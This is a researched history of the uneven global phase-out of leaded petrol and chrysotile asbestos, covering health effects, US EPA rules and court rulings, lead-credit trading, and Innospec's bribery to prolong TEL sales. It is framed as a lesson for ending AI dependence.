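# The slow and uneven worldwide end of leaded petrol and chrysotile asbestos, and what it implies for halting AI dependence

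## What leaded petrol and chrysotile asbestos are, and how long ending them has taken

Leaded petrol is motor fuel to which refiners have added a lead compound, usually tetraethyl lead (TEL), so that engines can run at higher power without damage. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers work into cement sheets, brake linings and insulation. Governments began to restrict both in earnest in the early 1970s. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, but chrysotile is still an ordinary traded good. It has been the only type of asbestos with significant commercial use this century. Flanagan (2026) estimates in *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary, that the world used 930,000 tonnes of asbestos fibre in 2025.

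### Lead in petrol

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel vapour and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Normally the mixture burns fairly slowly and evenly. *Motorenbenzin und Umwelt* (1976), by the Arbeitsgruppe für Fragen des Motorenbenzins, a Swiss federal working group, describes how the mixture can instead burn abruptly. The pressure jumps, and the heat of compression makes pockets of fuel ignite by themselves. The driver hears a knock, the engine loses power, and the strain can damage it. Octane rating measures a fuel's resistance to knock. An engine that compresses its fuel harder gets more useful energy from it but generally needs a higher octane rating, so a cheap way to raise octane was very valuable to carmakers.

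In December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding tetraethyl lead (TEL) to petrol prevented engine knock. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, two to four grams treated a gallon of petrol for about a penny. The laboratory had already found other additives, and lead was not technically the best of them. Ethanol was an alternative, but Kovarik's web history, also titled *ETHYL*, reports that it took about a pint and a half per gallon to match three grams of TEL. Lead also promised large profits. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, about $36 million a year. Two years later he told the American Chemical Society that TEL was the only material known to prevent knock. The European Environment Agency (EEA) disagrees in its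 review of the case, saying that an equally effective alcohol additive was available and that experts had assessed it as cleaner.

Lead poisons the nervous system, and the people who made TEL suffered first. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious and violent, and five of them died within a week. The public took in much smaller doses over many years. *Historical review of European gasoline lead content regulations* (Hagner, 1999) cites American studies from 1979 onwards that linked lead to slower mental and physical development in children, and to high blood pressure and a greater risk of heart disease in adults. The United Nations, which ran the campaign against leaded petrol, estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year (Chemistry World, 2021).

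The lead in petrol reached people through car exhaust. *Untersuchungen über die Bleigehalte der Luft, verursacht durch bleihaltiges Autobenzin* (Preis, 1957) reports measurements of lead in the air in and around Zurich, taken in the years after Switzerland first allowed leaded petrol for cars in 1947. Most of the particles were so fine that they drifted almost like a gas. The air held 0.05 micrograms of lead per cubic metre beside a road in Schlieren, outside the city, and 18.8 in the middle of a road tunnel. Some lead settled in street dust, which passing cars stirred up again, and some settled on plants that people and animals ate. The Arbeitsgruppe für Fragen des Motorenbenzins estimated in 1976 that traffic supplied between 15 and 50 per cent of all the lead that Swiss adults absorbed. The group thought this dose was most probably harmless, but later studies overturned that judgement.

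Cutting the lead in petrol reduced people's exposure. In the data series behind the German Environmental Specimen Bank's *Lead-in Petrol Act*, blood lead had fallen by 83 per cent, to under 15 micrograms per litre, by 2008. But lead does not decay, and according to Chemistry World, almost half of the lead in London's air in recent years came from petrol burned decades earlier.

### Chrysotile in cement, brakes and insulation

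Asbestos is the common name for six fibrous minerals. *Asbestos* (2024), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization (WHO), attributes its popularity to its strength and resistance to heat. An older WHO document, *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases*, adds that it conducts heat poorly and resists chemicals. The fibres reinforce thin cement roof sheets and water pipes, withstand heat and friction in brake shoes and clutches, and insulate boilers. Some chlorine plants still use asbestos diaphragms to separate chlorine from the caustic soda that forms alongside it. Flanagan expects demand to continue mainly in Asia, for cement pipe, roofing and other building materials, although glass, cellulose and several plastic fibres can replace asbestos.

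All six forms of asbestos, including chrysotile, cause cancer. According to WHO, asbestos causes cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, mesothelioma (a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen) and asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs). WHO and the International Labour Organization estimate from 2016 data that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year, over 70 per cent of all deaths from work-related cancer. WHO's earlier figure of 90,000, which is still in circulation, covered lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis.

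Chrysotile is dangerous when its fibres are inhaled, as happens to miners, factory workers and people who cut or fit products that contain it. Exposure continues for as long as the building stands, because repairs, demolition and storms break up old cement and release more fibres. WHO's older document attributes several thousand further deaths a year to asbestos in the living environment. Asbestos therefore takes longer to get rid of than petrol, which is gone once a car has burned it. If a country stops buying chrysotile today, its existing roofs will still contain it, and workers will keep dying for many years because the diseases take so long to appear.

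### Half a century of limits and bans

Which government acted first on leaded petrol depends on whether early bans and limits count, because none of them began a lasting phase-out, meaning a planned reduction to zero. *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline* (Umeda, 2022) recounts that New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales in 1924 after the refinery deaths, and that New York kept its ban for more than three years. Switzerland had a legal maximum for lead in petrol by the 1950s.

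In Japan, newspapers reported in April 1970 that people living near a busy Tokyo crossing had high blood lead. In June the trade ministry told industry to reduce tetraethyl lead (TEL) in petrol step by step, and in March 1971 the cabinet cut the legal maximum from 1.3 to 0.3 cubic centimetres per litre. Health was only part of the reason. Umeda found that the ministry and the carmakers had already turned to new technology that needed unleaded petrol in February 1970, because they expected stricter exhaust standards in the United States. The most important such technology turned out to be the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases and is ruined by lead.

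West Germany passed a law limiting lead in petrol in August 1971, the first in what is now the European Union. It allowed at most 0.40 grams of lead per litre from January 1972 and 0.15 grams from January 1976. The government's bill, in the Bundestag's *Verminderung der Luftverunreinigung durch Benzin* (1971), gives the average content then as 0.44 grams, so the first limit cut lead by only about a tenth, and most of the reduction came four years later. There was still little proof of harm at ordinary doses, and Hagner concludes that the Germans acted more as a precaution than in response to acute danger.

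West Germany's neighbours followed slowly. News of the German plan prompted the European Commission to propose 0.40 grams of lead per litre for the whole Community by 1976, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP, 2022). The figures a minister gave the UK Parliament in July 1978 (*Petrol lead content*) still ranged from 0.15 grams in West Germany to 0.64 in Ireland. Britain did not plan to reach 0.40 until January 1981, nine years after West Germany.

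A country that wants to cut lead in petrol might still wait because of its suppliers. *La Suisse face aux dangers de l'usage de l'essence au plomb (1921–2000)* (Pitteloud and Robert, 2025) describes a Swiss government that wanted lower limits but bought much of its petrol from countries that had not yet cut theirs. West Germany supplied only 8.6 per cent of Swiss petrol imports in 1978. Importers warned of shortages and higher prices, and the limit for premium petrol, which made up almost two thirds of sales, stayed at 0.40 grams of lead per litre.

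The first asbestos bans covered single uses. Denmark banned asbestos in insulation in 1972 (Kazan-Allen, 2025, *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*). In 1983 Iceland became the first country to ban most forms of asbestos, though with exceptions (Haynes, 2010, *A Worn-Out Welcome*). The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, had 72 entries on its list *Current Asbestos Bans* (2025) in September 2025, or 69 without the territories of Gibraltar, Greenland and New Caledonia. The list includes countries that exempt minor uses such as specialist seals. WHO says only that more than 50 of its member states have bans.

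| Date | Substance | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1923 | Lead | Leaded petrol goes on sale in the United States | Kovarik |
| June 1970 | Lead | Japan's trade ministry calls for gradual cuts | Umeda |
| August 1971 | Lead | West Germany passes its two-step limit | Hagner |
| 1972 | Asbestos | Denmark bans asbestos insulation | Kazan-Allen |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Iceland bans most asbestos | Haynes |
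| 1986 | Lead | Japan's road petrol becomes entirely lead-free | Umeda |
| January 2005 | Asbestos | EU deadline for ending chrysotile use, with one exemption | Kazan-Allen |
| July 2021 | Lead | Algeria ends the last legal sales for road vehicles | Chemistry World |
| September 2025 | Asbestos | 72 countries and territories have bans | IBAS |

Leaded road petrol took 51 years to disappear after Japan's first cuts. When Iceland acted on asbestos, the world was using 4.3 to 4.7 million tonnes a year. Forty-two years later, it was still using about a fifth of that.

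### Four meanings of "ended"

A statement that a country has ended its use of asbestos or leaded petrol may refer to a legal ban or to the end of sales, production or exports. These events can happen decades apart.

A legal ban doesn't always end use, because it may go unenforced or be repealed. The Seychelles banned asbestos imports in 2009, but traders were still bringing in asbestos products three years later, according to IBAS. Moscow banned leaded petrol several times from 1956 on. Anna Orlova, who directed a Russian-American project on lead, says in The Moscow Times article *Russia's Undertested Children Face Lead Poisoning Menace* that the ban "was a slogan. It never worked." Yet Thomas and Orlova (2001), in *Soviet and Post-Soviet Environmental Management*, conclude that Soviet bans on leaded petrol appear to have been effective. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the date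 of a ban doesn't show whether it worked. Mongolia banned five types of asbestos in 2010 but rescinded the ban a year later so that power plants and some other industries could keep using asbestos products.

Sales end when nobody can buy the product any more, which may happen without a ban. The Japanese refiner Cosmo Energy says all production and sales of leaded petrol in Japan ended in 1987, a year after Umeda's date for lead-free road petrol. It links this to the disappearance of old cars whose valves wore out on unleaded fuel. Sales can also end for one use and continue for another. In 2021 UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, announced that no driver could legally fill up with leaded petrol, but this did not cover aircraft. Switzerland has banned lead in car petrol since 2000 but still allows it in fuel for small planes, with a ban planned from 2032, according to BAG, the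 Swiss federal health office.

Production can stop long before use does. The last asbestos mine in the United States closed in 2002. American chlorine plants then relied on imports until the government banned them in May 2024, and under current rules the last of these plants may keep using stockpiled asbestos until 2036.

Exports often continue after a country bans asbestos at home. Croatia's ban took effect in January 2006, and six weeks later it again allowed factories to make asbestos products for export. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, yet the country's only producer reported export sales of nearly 167,000 tonnes in 2024. International law does little to stop this trade. A few states have even kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam Convention's list of chemicals that exporters may ship only as the importing country's recorded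 decision allows.

The dates differ because different people control them. A parliament can close its own market but cannot control what a neighbouring country buys. A mine that has lost its domestic customers can stay open as long as another country allows imports of the fibre, and a country without a mine can keep roofing houses with asbestos cement as long as someone sells it the material. In 2025 almost all newly mined asbestos came from Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. Anyone asking whether the world could halt its dependence on AI can learn most from this late stage, when most countries have given a product up, and from what decides whether the remaining users and sellers stop.

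## The United States: leaded petrol gone by 1996, chrysotile banned only in 2024

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated both substances. It set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and by 1996 leaded fuel for road vehicles was illegal. It began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued one in 1989, but a court overturned most of it in 1991, and the EPA did not issue another until 2024. Americans had almost stopped using each product by the time of its final ban, so most of this history is about what reduced use before then.

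### Unleaded petrol for a new kind of car

In 1973 American petrol contained an average of two to three grams of lead per US gallon (roughly 0.5 to 0.8 grams per litre), which added up to about 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to EPA (1996). This was more lead per litre than West German petrol contained before that country's first limit.

EPA wrote two sets of rules that year. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996) recounts that the January rules were meant to ensure that drivers could buy unleaded petrol, which cars with catalytic converters would need. The December rules were meant to reduce the lead in leaded petrol, because EPA had found that exhaust lead endangered the health of people in cities, especially children.

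In a catalytic converter, exhaust flows over a thin layer of metal that helps turn carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metal and stops the reactions. New cars with converters went on sale from the 1975 model year. To keep leaded fuel out of them, EPA required carmakers to fit a fuel inlet that only an unleaded nozzle would enter, and required petrol stations to offer unleaded, according to Newell and Rogers's *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (2003). Demand for lead then shrank whenever a driver scrapped an old car and bought a new one. Unleaded petrol's market share rose from 27.5 per cent in 1977 to about 96 per cent in 1991, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Refiners Scramble to Meet Reformulated Gasoline Mandate* (1992).

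The limits on refiners took effect more slowly. According to a 1985 EPA press release, the original plan was to reach 0.5 grams of lead per gallon by 1980 at large refineries and by 1982 at small ones. Refiners could average over all the petrol they made, including unleaded, so a refiner whose output was half unleaded could put a full gram into each leaded gallon and still comply. This rewarded refiners for making more unleaded petrol without requiring them to reduce the lead in the rest. EPA also postponed the first deadline from 1975 to October 1979 and allowed the smallest refineries up to 2.65 grams. Even so, Newell and Rogers report that the limits and the replacement of older cars had together cut lead levels by about 80 per cent by the early 1980s.

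### A market in lead rights

The programme nearly ended at that point. President Reagan's administration wanted to reduce regulation, and EPA considered relaxing the limits. Makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing from petrol anyway. Small refiners said they lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead and could not comply in time.

In 1982 EPA dropped the idea of loosening the limits on lead and tightened them instead. One reason was that the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, had released new evidence of the harm that lead does. Another was that some large refiners had already paid for the equipment to do without lead, and looser limits would have helped competitors who hadn't. *Leading the Charge*, a business history of the episode, adds that the public was firmly against deregulation. The new limit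 was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, and refiners could no longer count their unleaded output towards it.

To make the limit bearable for small refiners, EPA let refineries trade the right to use lead. Suppose refiner A makes 100 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon. The limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows A 110 million grams, but A uses only 90 million and can sell the right to use the other 20 million. Refiner B makes 50 million gallons, so it is allowed 55 million grams. If B buys A's 20 million, it may use 75 million, or 1.5 grams per gallon. Together they use 165 million grams of lead in 150 million gallons, which still averages 1.1 grams per gallon.

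Trading leaves the country with the same total amount of lead as if each refiner had met the limit alone, but at a lower cost. Refiner A can remove lead for less than the price of the right to use it, so it sells rights to refiner B, which can't. Before 1985 the price was typically under one cent a gram, so B would have paid less than $200,000. The trades were also unlikely to concentrate lead in particular towns, because where a refinery was had little to do with where drivers burned its petrol.

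Nobody had run such a market on this scale before. In January 1983 a federal appeals court struck down a temporary limit of 1.90 grams for small refiners, partly because EPA had little evidence that a market would develop fast enough for those refiners to comply, according to the law reporter ELR's summary, *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). The market did develop, and Newell and Rogers report that traded rights rose from about 7 per cent of all the lead in use in the third quarter of 1983 to over 50 per cent in the second quarter of 1987. They also cite an estimate that the cost and trouble of finding partners prevented only about a tenth of the trades that would otherwise have happened.

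Trading had a loophole, though. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so anyone who diluted leaded petrol created rights to sell. A service station that mixed ten gallons of alcohol into ninety of petrol at the limit got a hundred gallons containing 99 grams of lead, when the rules allowed 110. By the start of 1985 some 300 of these alcohol blenders were reporting trades to EPA, and a year later there were twice as many, outnumbering the 250 or so real refineries. Their reports were full of errors, and while EPA's staff checked them by hand, blenders could sell invalid rights and disappear.

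### From 1.1 grams to a ban

In March 1985 EPA ordered a much deeper cut. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the limit fell from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986. The 1986 limit, about 0.03 grams per litre, was less than a fifth of West Germany's limit of 0.15. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reported that EPA's experts expected the cut to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

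EPA also had a strong economic case, which Newell and Rogers summarise. In 1983 dollars, the agency expected the 0.10 limit to cost $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits to children's health worth about $600 million that year. Car owners would save about $900 million on maintenance, because leaded petrol corrodes engines and exhausts. Better fuel economy and lower emissions of other exhaust pollutants would be worth about $400 million more. Together, these benefits were about three times the cost. EPA estimated a further $5 billion a year from lower blood pressure in adults, but its case did not depend on this estimate, which relied on much newer research.

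Refiners that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could bank part of the difference and use it in 1986 and 1987. EPA expected them to bank between 7.0 and 9.1 billion grams, and they banked 10.6 billion. Lead levels therefore stayed above 0.10 grams for a while after that limit took effect, in exchange for larger cuts in 1985. To replace the octane that lead had provided, refiners relied most on isomerisation, a process that rearranges fuel molecules into shapes that resist knock. Other additives supplied about a third of the replacement octane.

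EPA still allowed some lead in petrol to protect old engines. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) describes three vehicle studies from which EPA concluded that engines built for leaded petrol needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon to avoid damage. EPA had also estimated that a complete ban from 1988 would cost $149 million and bring benefits of at least $193 million, but it chose to wait.

In 1990 Congress banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles after 31 December 1995. EPA estimated that by 1988 refiners were already using less than one per cent of the lead they had used in 1970. By early 1996 only one refiner still made leaded petrol, for uses other than road vehicles. The ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery or boats, and it did not stop makers of the lead additive from selling it abroad.

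When the ban took effect, Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, said that lead in American children's blood had fallen by 70 per cent, but she gave no starting year. Blood tests also pick up lead from old paint and other sources, so the figure does not measure the effect of petrol alone.

Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 per cent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons, to the limits on refiners. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars. Federal exhaust rules had put catalytic converters into new cars, and EPA required those cars to use unleaded petrol. Regulation therefore explains nearly all of the decline, although the rules with the largest effect were aimed mainly at other pollutants.

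### The 1989 asbestos ban and its defeat in court

Unlike leaded petrol, which damaged catalytic converters, asbestos did not damage a product that the law required people to buy, so EPA had to argue for a ban on health grounds alone, one use at a time.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, limited airborne asbestos to 12 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1971 and had lowered the limit to 0.2 by 1991. EPA thought this insufficient, because workplace rules don't protect people who repair a car at home or live with crumbling insulation. Its experts reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos of any type could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989, EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on chemicals, to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. The ban was to cover flooring, roofing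 felt and clothing from 1990, most brakes and other friction products from 1993, and the remaining products, including cement pipe and shingles, from 1996. The agency expected it to save 202 lives by 2000, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Asbestos companies sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, threw out most of the ban. The court's opinion, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), rests mainly on the law's requirement that EPA control an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements". A ban was the most burdensome measure available, so before choosing it EPA had to work out what milder ones, such as warning labels or stricter workplace limits, would cost and how many lives they would save. EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action.

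Smith also thought that parts of the ban cost far too much. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, and banning shingles would save a third of a life for at least $23 million. He wrote in a footnote that more than a dozen Americans could be expected to die from swallowing toothpicks over the same 13 years, more than twice the number of deaths that the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

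These ratios probably overstate the cost of each life saved, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and EPA counted benefits only up to 2000. A worker who started at twenty in 1991 would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count ended. Smith knew this but faulted the agency for it. He wrote that EPA had chosen the short period and so could not rely on a large but uncounted benefit to justify almost any expense.

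The opinion is more persuasive on substitutes. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths that EPA hoped to prevent, and Smith called its work on them the most impressive part of the rule and was tempted to uphold it. But an engineering study commissioned by EPA left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and EPA had not compared the possible road deaths with the cancers avoided. For water pipe, the most likely replacement was PVC, whose manufacture exposes workers to a known carcinogen. EPA also made a procedural error. After the hearings had closed, it added exposure estimates borrowed from similar jobs, which opponents had no chance to question. These raised the estimated number of lives saved by more than a third.

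The asbestos industry lost on some points. It had argued that some kinds of asbestos were less dangerous than others, but the judges left EPA free to treat them all alike. They also refused to hear the complaints of a Canadian mining company and Canadian unions, because the law concerned only the American economy. A small part of the ban survived, covering flooring felt, several kinds of paper and any use of asbestos invented after August 1989.

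Smith had sent the rule back for more work, and his remarks on new cars suggest that the court might well have upheld a narrower ban on brakes, but EPA did not try one. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the ruling the agency never again used this authority to seek a ban on a chemical, and that the law was long considered a dead letter. The gap of nearly 35 years between the two asbestos bans is therefore due partly to the court and partly to EPA's decision to give up.

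### A new law and a second ban

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". EPA must now first decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must regulate it until the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA still has to consider costs and substitutes, but only when it chooses among measures and sets deadlines. The chrysotile ban of March 2024 was the first rule EPA completed under the new system, according to EHS Today's *EPA Bans Last Form of Asbestos* (2024).

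When EPA banned chrysotile in 2024, the only remaining users of raw asbestos were eight plants that made chlorine and caustic soda, with about a third of the country's capacity. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) estimates that converting them would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. EPA expected the owners to convert over the coming decades anyway and to save energy by doing so, so most of that was not a cost of the rule. The agency estimated the net effect on the industry at between a saving of $1 million a year and a cost of $43 million a year, depending on the price of caustic soda and how it weighted future costs. It valued the cancers that the ban would prevent at no more than about $6,000 a year.

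That sum leaves out asbestosis and several uses for which EPA lacked data. It also leaves out cleaner air from lower electricity use, which could be worth millions. Still, a ban with such small measured health benefits would have had little chance of surviving the test Smith applied in 1991.

Most of the argument was about how long chlorine plants could keep using asbestos. In 2022 EPA proposed two years. Companies and local officials objected that cities need chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and that few suppliers could do the conversions. EPA settled on five years, with extensions for a company that converts several plants one after another to membrane cells, the more efficient but more complicated alternative. OxyChem had shown EPA a detailed schedule for three such plants. Olin asked for seven years for a simpler conversion, and EPA refused because Olin hadn't explained why it needed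 to wait two years before starting.

| Use of chrysotile | Last day allowed |
|---|---|
| Importing asbestos for chlorine plants | 28 May 2024 |
| New supplies of vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks and miscellaneous gaskets | 25 November 2024 |
| New sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | 27 May 2026 |
| Most chlorine plants; new gaskets for titanium dioxide and most nuclear work | 28 May 2029 |
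| Up to two plants of a company converting several to membranes | 25 May 2032 |
| The last plant of a company converting three or more | 26 May 2036 |
| New gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina | 31 December 2037 |

Brakes and gaskets already in use may stay in place until they wear out. Until the chlorine plants convert, they must keep workers' average exposure at or below 0.005 fibres per cubic centimetre, a fortieth of the OSHA limit in 1991. The rule does not cover the other five types of asbestos or the old asbestos in American buildings.

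### EPA's retreat in 2025 and the ruling of 2026

The new ban drew lawsuits from both sides. Chemical industry associations said it went too far. The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more of the workers who handle asbestos gaskets, and health groups and firefighters wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos. All the cases ended up before the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban.

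After the administration changed, EPA asked the court on 16 June 2025 to pause the case for six months so that it could reconsider parts of the rule, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *EPA Withdraws Motion to Hold Asbestos Case in Abeyance* (2025). Rewriting the rule could have taken two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). EPA withdrew the request on 7 July, a reversal that E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* described as a surprise.

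EPA said it had wanted to protect workers better. In PBS's *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*, a spokeswoman says the agency meant to reconsider the safeguards for everyone who replaces asbestos gaskets. EPA said it would now see whether written guidance could clarify them. The agency may have had no other reason, but this one doesn't explain why it first thought it needed a new rule and three weeks later thought it didn't.

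On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge. Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires a party to show that the rule causes it, or its members, a real injury that the court could remedy. The judges had raised the issue of standing themselves a few days before the hearing.

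*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, explains why each group failed to establish standing. The industry associations had treated their standing as obvious. But Olin, the only company that sued in its own name, dropped out in May 2026, and the record did not show which firms belonged to which association when the associations sued. The Steelworkers addressed standing only in a footnote and named no exposed member. The health groups and firefighters filed their evidence on time, but the judges found the risk to their members too speculative.

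The ban therefore stands, with the gaps that the union and the health groups complained about. It survived because of how its opponents argued their case, and the judges did not address whether EPA had applied the new law correctly. Engelhardt noted that another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the merits earlier in 2026. EPA's next ban may not survive in court.

### Why asbestos use fell before the ban

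American consumption of raw asbestos fell from a peak of 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 50 tonnes in 2025, by Flanagan's estimate, with the 2025 amount coming entirely from stockpiles. The 2025 figure is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how much asbestos the chlorine plants have in store. Flanagan therefore estimates each year's consumption as the average of five years' imports. The United States imported 41 tonnes in 2021, 224 in 2022 and none in the following three years, which averages 53. By this method the estimate will reach zero in 2027, even if some plants are still using old stock. The scale of the decline is still clear, and almost all of it came before 2024.

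The 1989 ban can't explain much of it either. After the court's decision, American companies could again legally make asbestos brakes, cement pipe and shingles. Yet since 2015 at the latest, chlorine plants have been the country's only users of raw fibre. Every other manufacturer had given it up, in most cases without a ban on its product. Carmakers had started early, and Smith noted that nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes when EPA issued its first ban.

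That leaves workplace limits, lawsuits and better substitutes as the main possible explanations. Flanagan credits "health and liability issues" without dividing the effect between them, and the dates don't show which mattered more. OSHA set its first limit in 1971. In 1973, the year of peak consumption, the Fifth Circuit decided *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an insulation worker's case that Gelman describes as the start of modern asbestos litigation. Both pressures then grew for decades. OSHA's limit became sixty times stricter between 1971 and 1991, which made it more expensive to handle fibre legally. Because the diseases take so long to develop, a company that kept selling asbestos was adding to the claims it might face thirty years later.

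After the court cancelled EPA's ban in 1991, sick workers and customers could still sue manufacturers. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a likely reason why companies did not go back to asbestos, although workplace limits and public fear of the material would have discouraged them too.

Several factors may explain why chlorine plants kept using asbestos the longest. They use it inside closed cells, and EPA's very low estimate of cancers avoided suggests that few people were at risk, so the owners probably had less to fear from lawsuits than makers of insulation or brakes. Conversion was also expensive, at roughly $350 million to $425 million per plant. The owners were already moving away from asbestos, but slowly, and they had no deadline for finishing until the 2024 rule set one.

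## Innospec: the last maker of the lead additive and its remaining customers

After the American ban, makers of TEL could still sell it to refineries abroad. Octel, a company listed in New York with its main factory at Ellesmere Port in north-west England, had most of that trade. It renamed itself Innospec in 2006. Britain banned leaded petrol in 2000, but Innospec went on selling TEL for cars in other countries until June 2020. In 2010 it admitted in court that, for part of that time, it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying TEL.

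### Profits from a shrinking market

Octel's American parent, Great Lakes Chemical, spun it off in May 1998. Octel Corp.'s *Form 10-K* (1999), a filing for American investors, reports that the company made about 80 per cent of the TEL the world used and sold it to some 200 refineries. TEL brought in 79 per cent of its revenue. World demand had been falling by about 12 per cent a year since 1990, and managers expected the decline to speed up to 15 per cent.

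Refineries need expensive equipment to make petrol without lead, so Octel expected some to keep buying TEL until they closed. This let Octel raise prices. According to Octel Corp.'s *2000 Annual Report*, higher prices made up for much of the fall in demand between 1989 and 1995. After that, sellers competed harder for the remaining customers, and general price rises became difficult.

Octel responded by reducing the competition. Octel Corp.'s *2002 Annual Report* describes the strategy as "to win the endgame for TEL". In October 1998 Octel and its American rival Ethyl Corporation agreed to sell TEL under Octel's name outside North America and the European Union. Octel then bought Alcor Chemie, a Swiss TEL company. A third competitor, Veritel, sold TEL from a Russian plant, which stopped making it at the end of 2001 for economic and environmental reasons. Under an earlier agreement, Octel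 then owed Veritel $70 million, and Ethyl covered 32 per cent. Ethyl could afford its share because it had earned $19.6 million from the TEL marketing agreements in the first half of 2001 alone, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2002).

| Year | TEL sales ($ million) | Gross profit ($ million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 383.7 | 203.1 | 53% |
| 1999 | 396.1 | 155.5 | 39% |
| 2000 | 300.6 | 129.1 | 43% |
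| 2001 | 265.0 | 134.6 | 51% |
| 2002 | 256.7 | 136.3 | 53% |
| 2018 | 33.7 | 12.1 | 36% |
| 2019 | 21.0 | 1.7 | 8% |

The figures come from the company's annual reports. Those for 2018 and 2019 include some income from cleaning up old TEL equipment at refineries.

Sales fell by a third between 1998 and 2002, yet Octel kept more than half of its TEL revenue as gross profit in both years. It cut costs by closing its French and Italian plants in 1996 and its German one in 2002, and by reducing capacity at Ellesmere Port from 66,000 tonnes a year to 30,000.

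It also charged more. Sales divided by tonnage give an average price of about $6,000 a tonne in 1998. Indonesia paid about $10,700 a tonne for an order in January 2005, and Iraq paid about $13,900 under a contract that ran until 2007. These figures overstate the increase, because the 1998 average includes cheap wholesale deliveries to Ethyl and the dollar had since fallen against the euro, in which Octel priced the Iraqi contract.

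By then North America and Europe had largely stopped buying, and the company depended on a few large customers elsewhere. Octel Corp.'s *Form 10-K* (2004) lists two unnamed customers that each paid it more than $50 million in 2003, so losing either would have hurt the company far more than losing one refinery out of 200.

### Bribes in Indonesia and Iraq

On 18 March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*, the American charges covered bribes in Iraq and sales to Cuba that breached the US embargo. The British charges covered bribes in Indonesia. The same day, Innospec settled a complaint by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2010), over both bribery schemes. The SEC calculated that the company had paid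 $6.3 million in bribes and promised $2.9 million more, for contracts that earned it $60.1 million in profit.

Indonesia had planned to end the use of leaded petrol in 1999, according to The Jakarta Post (2010). From 2000 at the latest, Octel rewarded a senior Indonesian energy official for his country's purchases of TEL, at $40 a tonne on orders above 4,000 tonnes a year and $50 a tonne on orders above 5,000. It owed him $556,025 for the first two years. *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) quotes a court document in which Britain's Serious Fraud Office names Rachmat Sudibyo, director general of oil and gas until August 2002, as a recipient of bribes. Rachmat denied the allegation.

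Octel also sent $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in return for all the TEL business of Pertamina, the state oil company, from 2000 to 2003. In a May 2004 email, an employee of Octel's Indonesian agent wrote that the agent was working to stop officials from switching to unleaded fuel in January 2005, and that he might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities". That January, Pertamina ordered another 446 tonnes, and Octel paid $300,000 intended for a Pertamina official.

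Nobody knows how much money reached Indonesian officials. The SEC counted $2.9 million, while The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* reports more than $8.5 million. Octel paid its agents both for real work and for passing on bribes, so the total depends on how much of their commission investigators count as corrupt.

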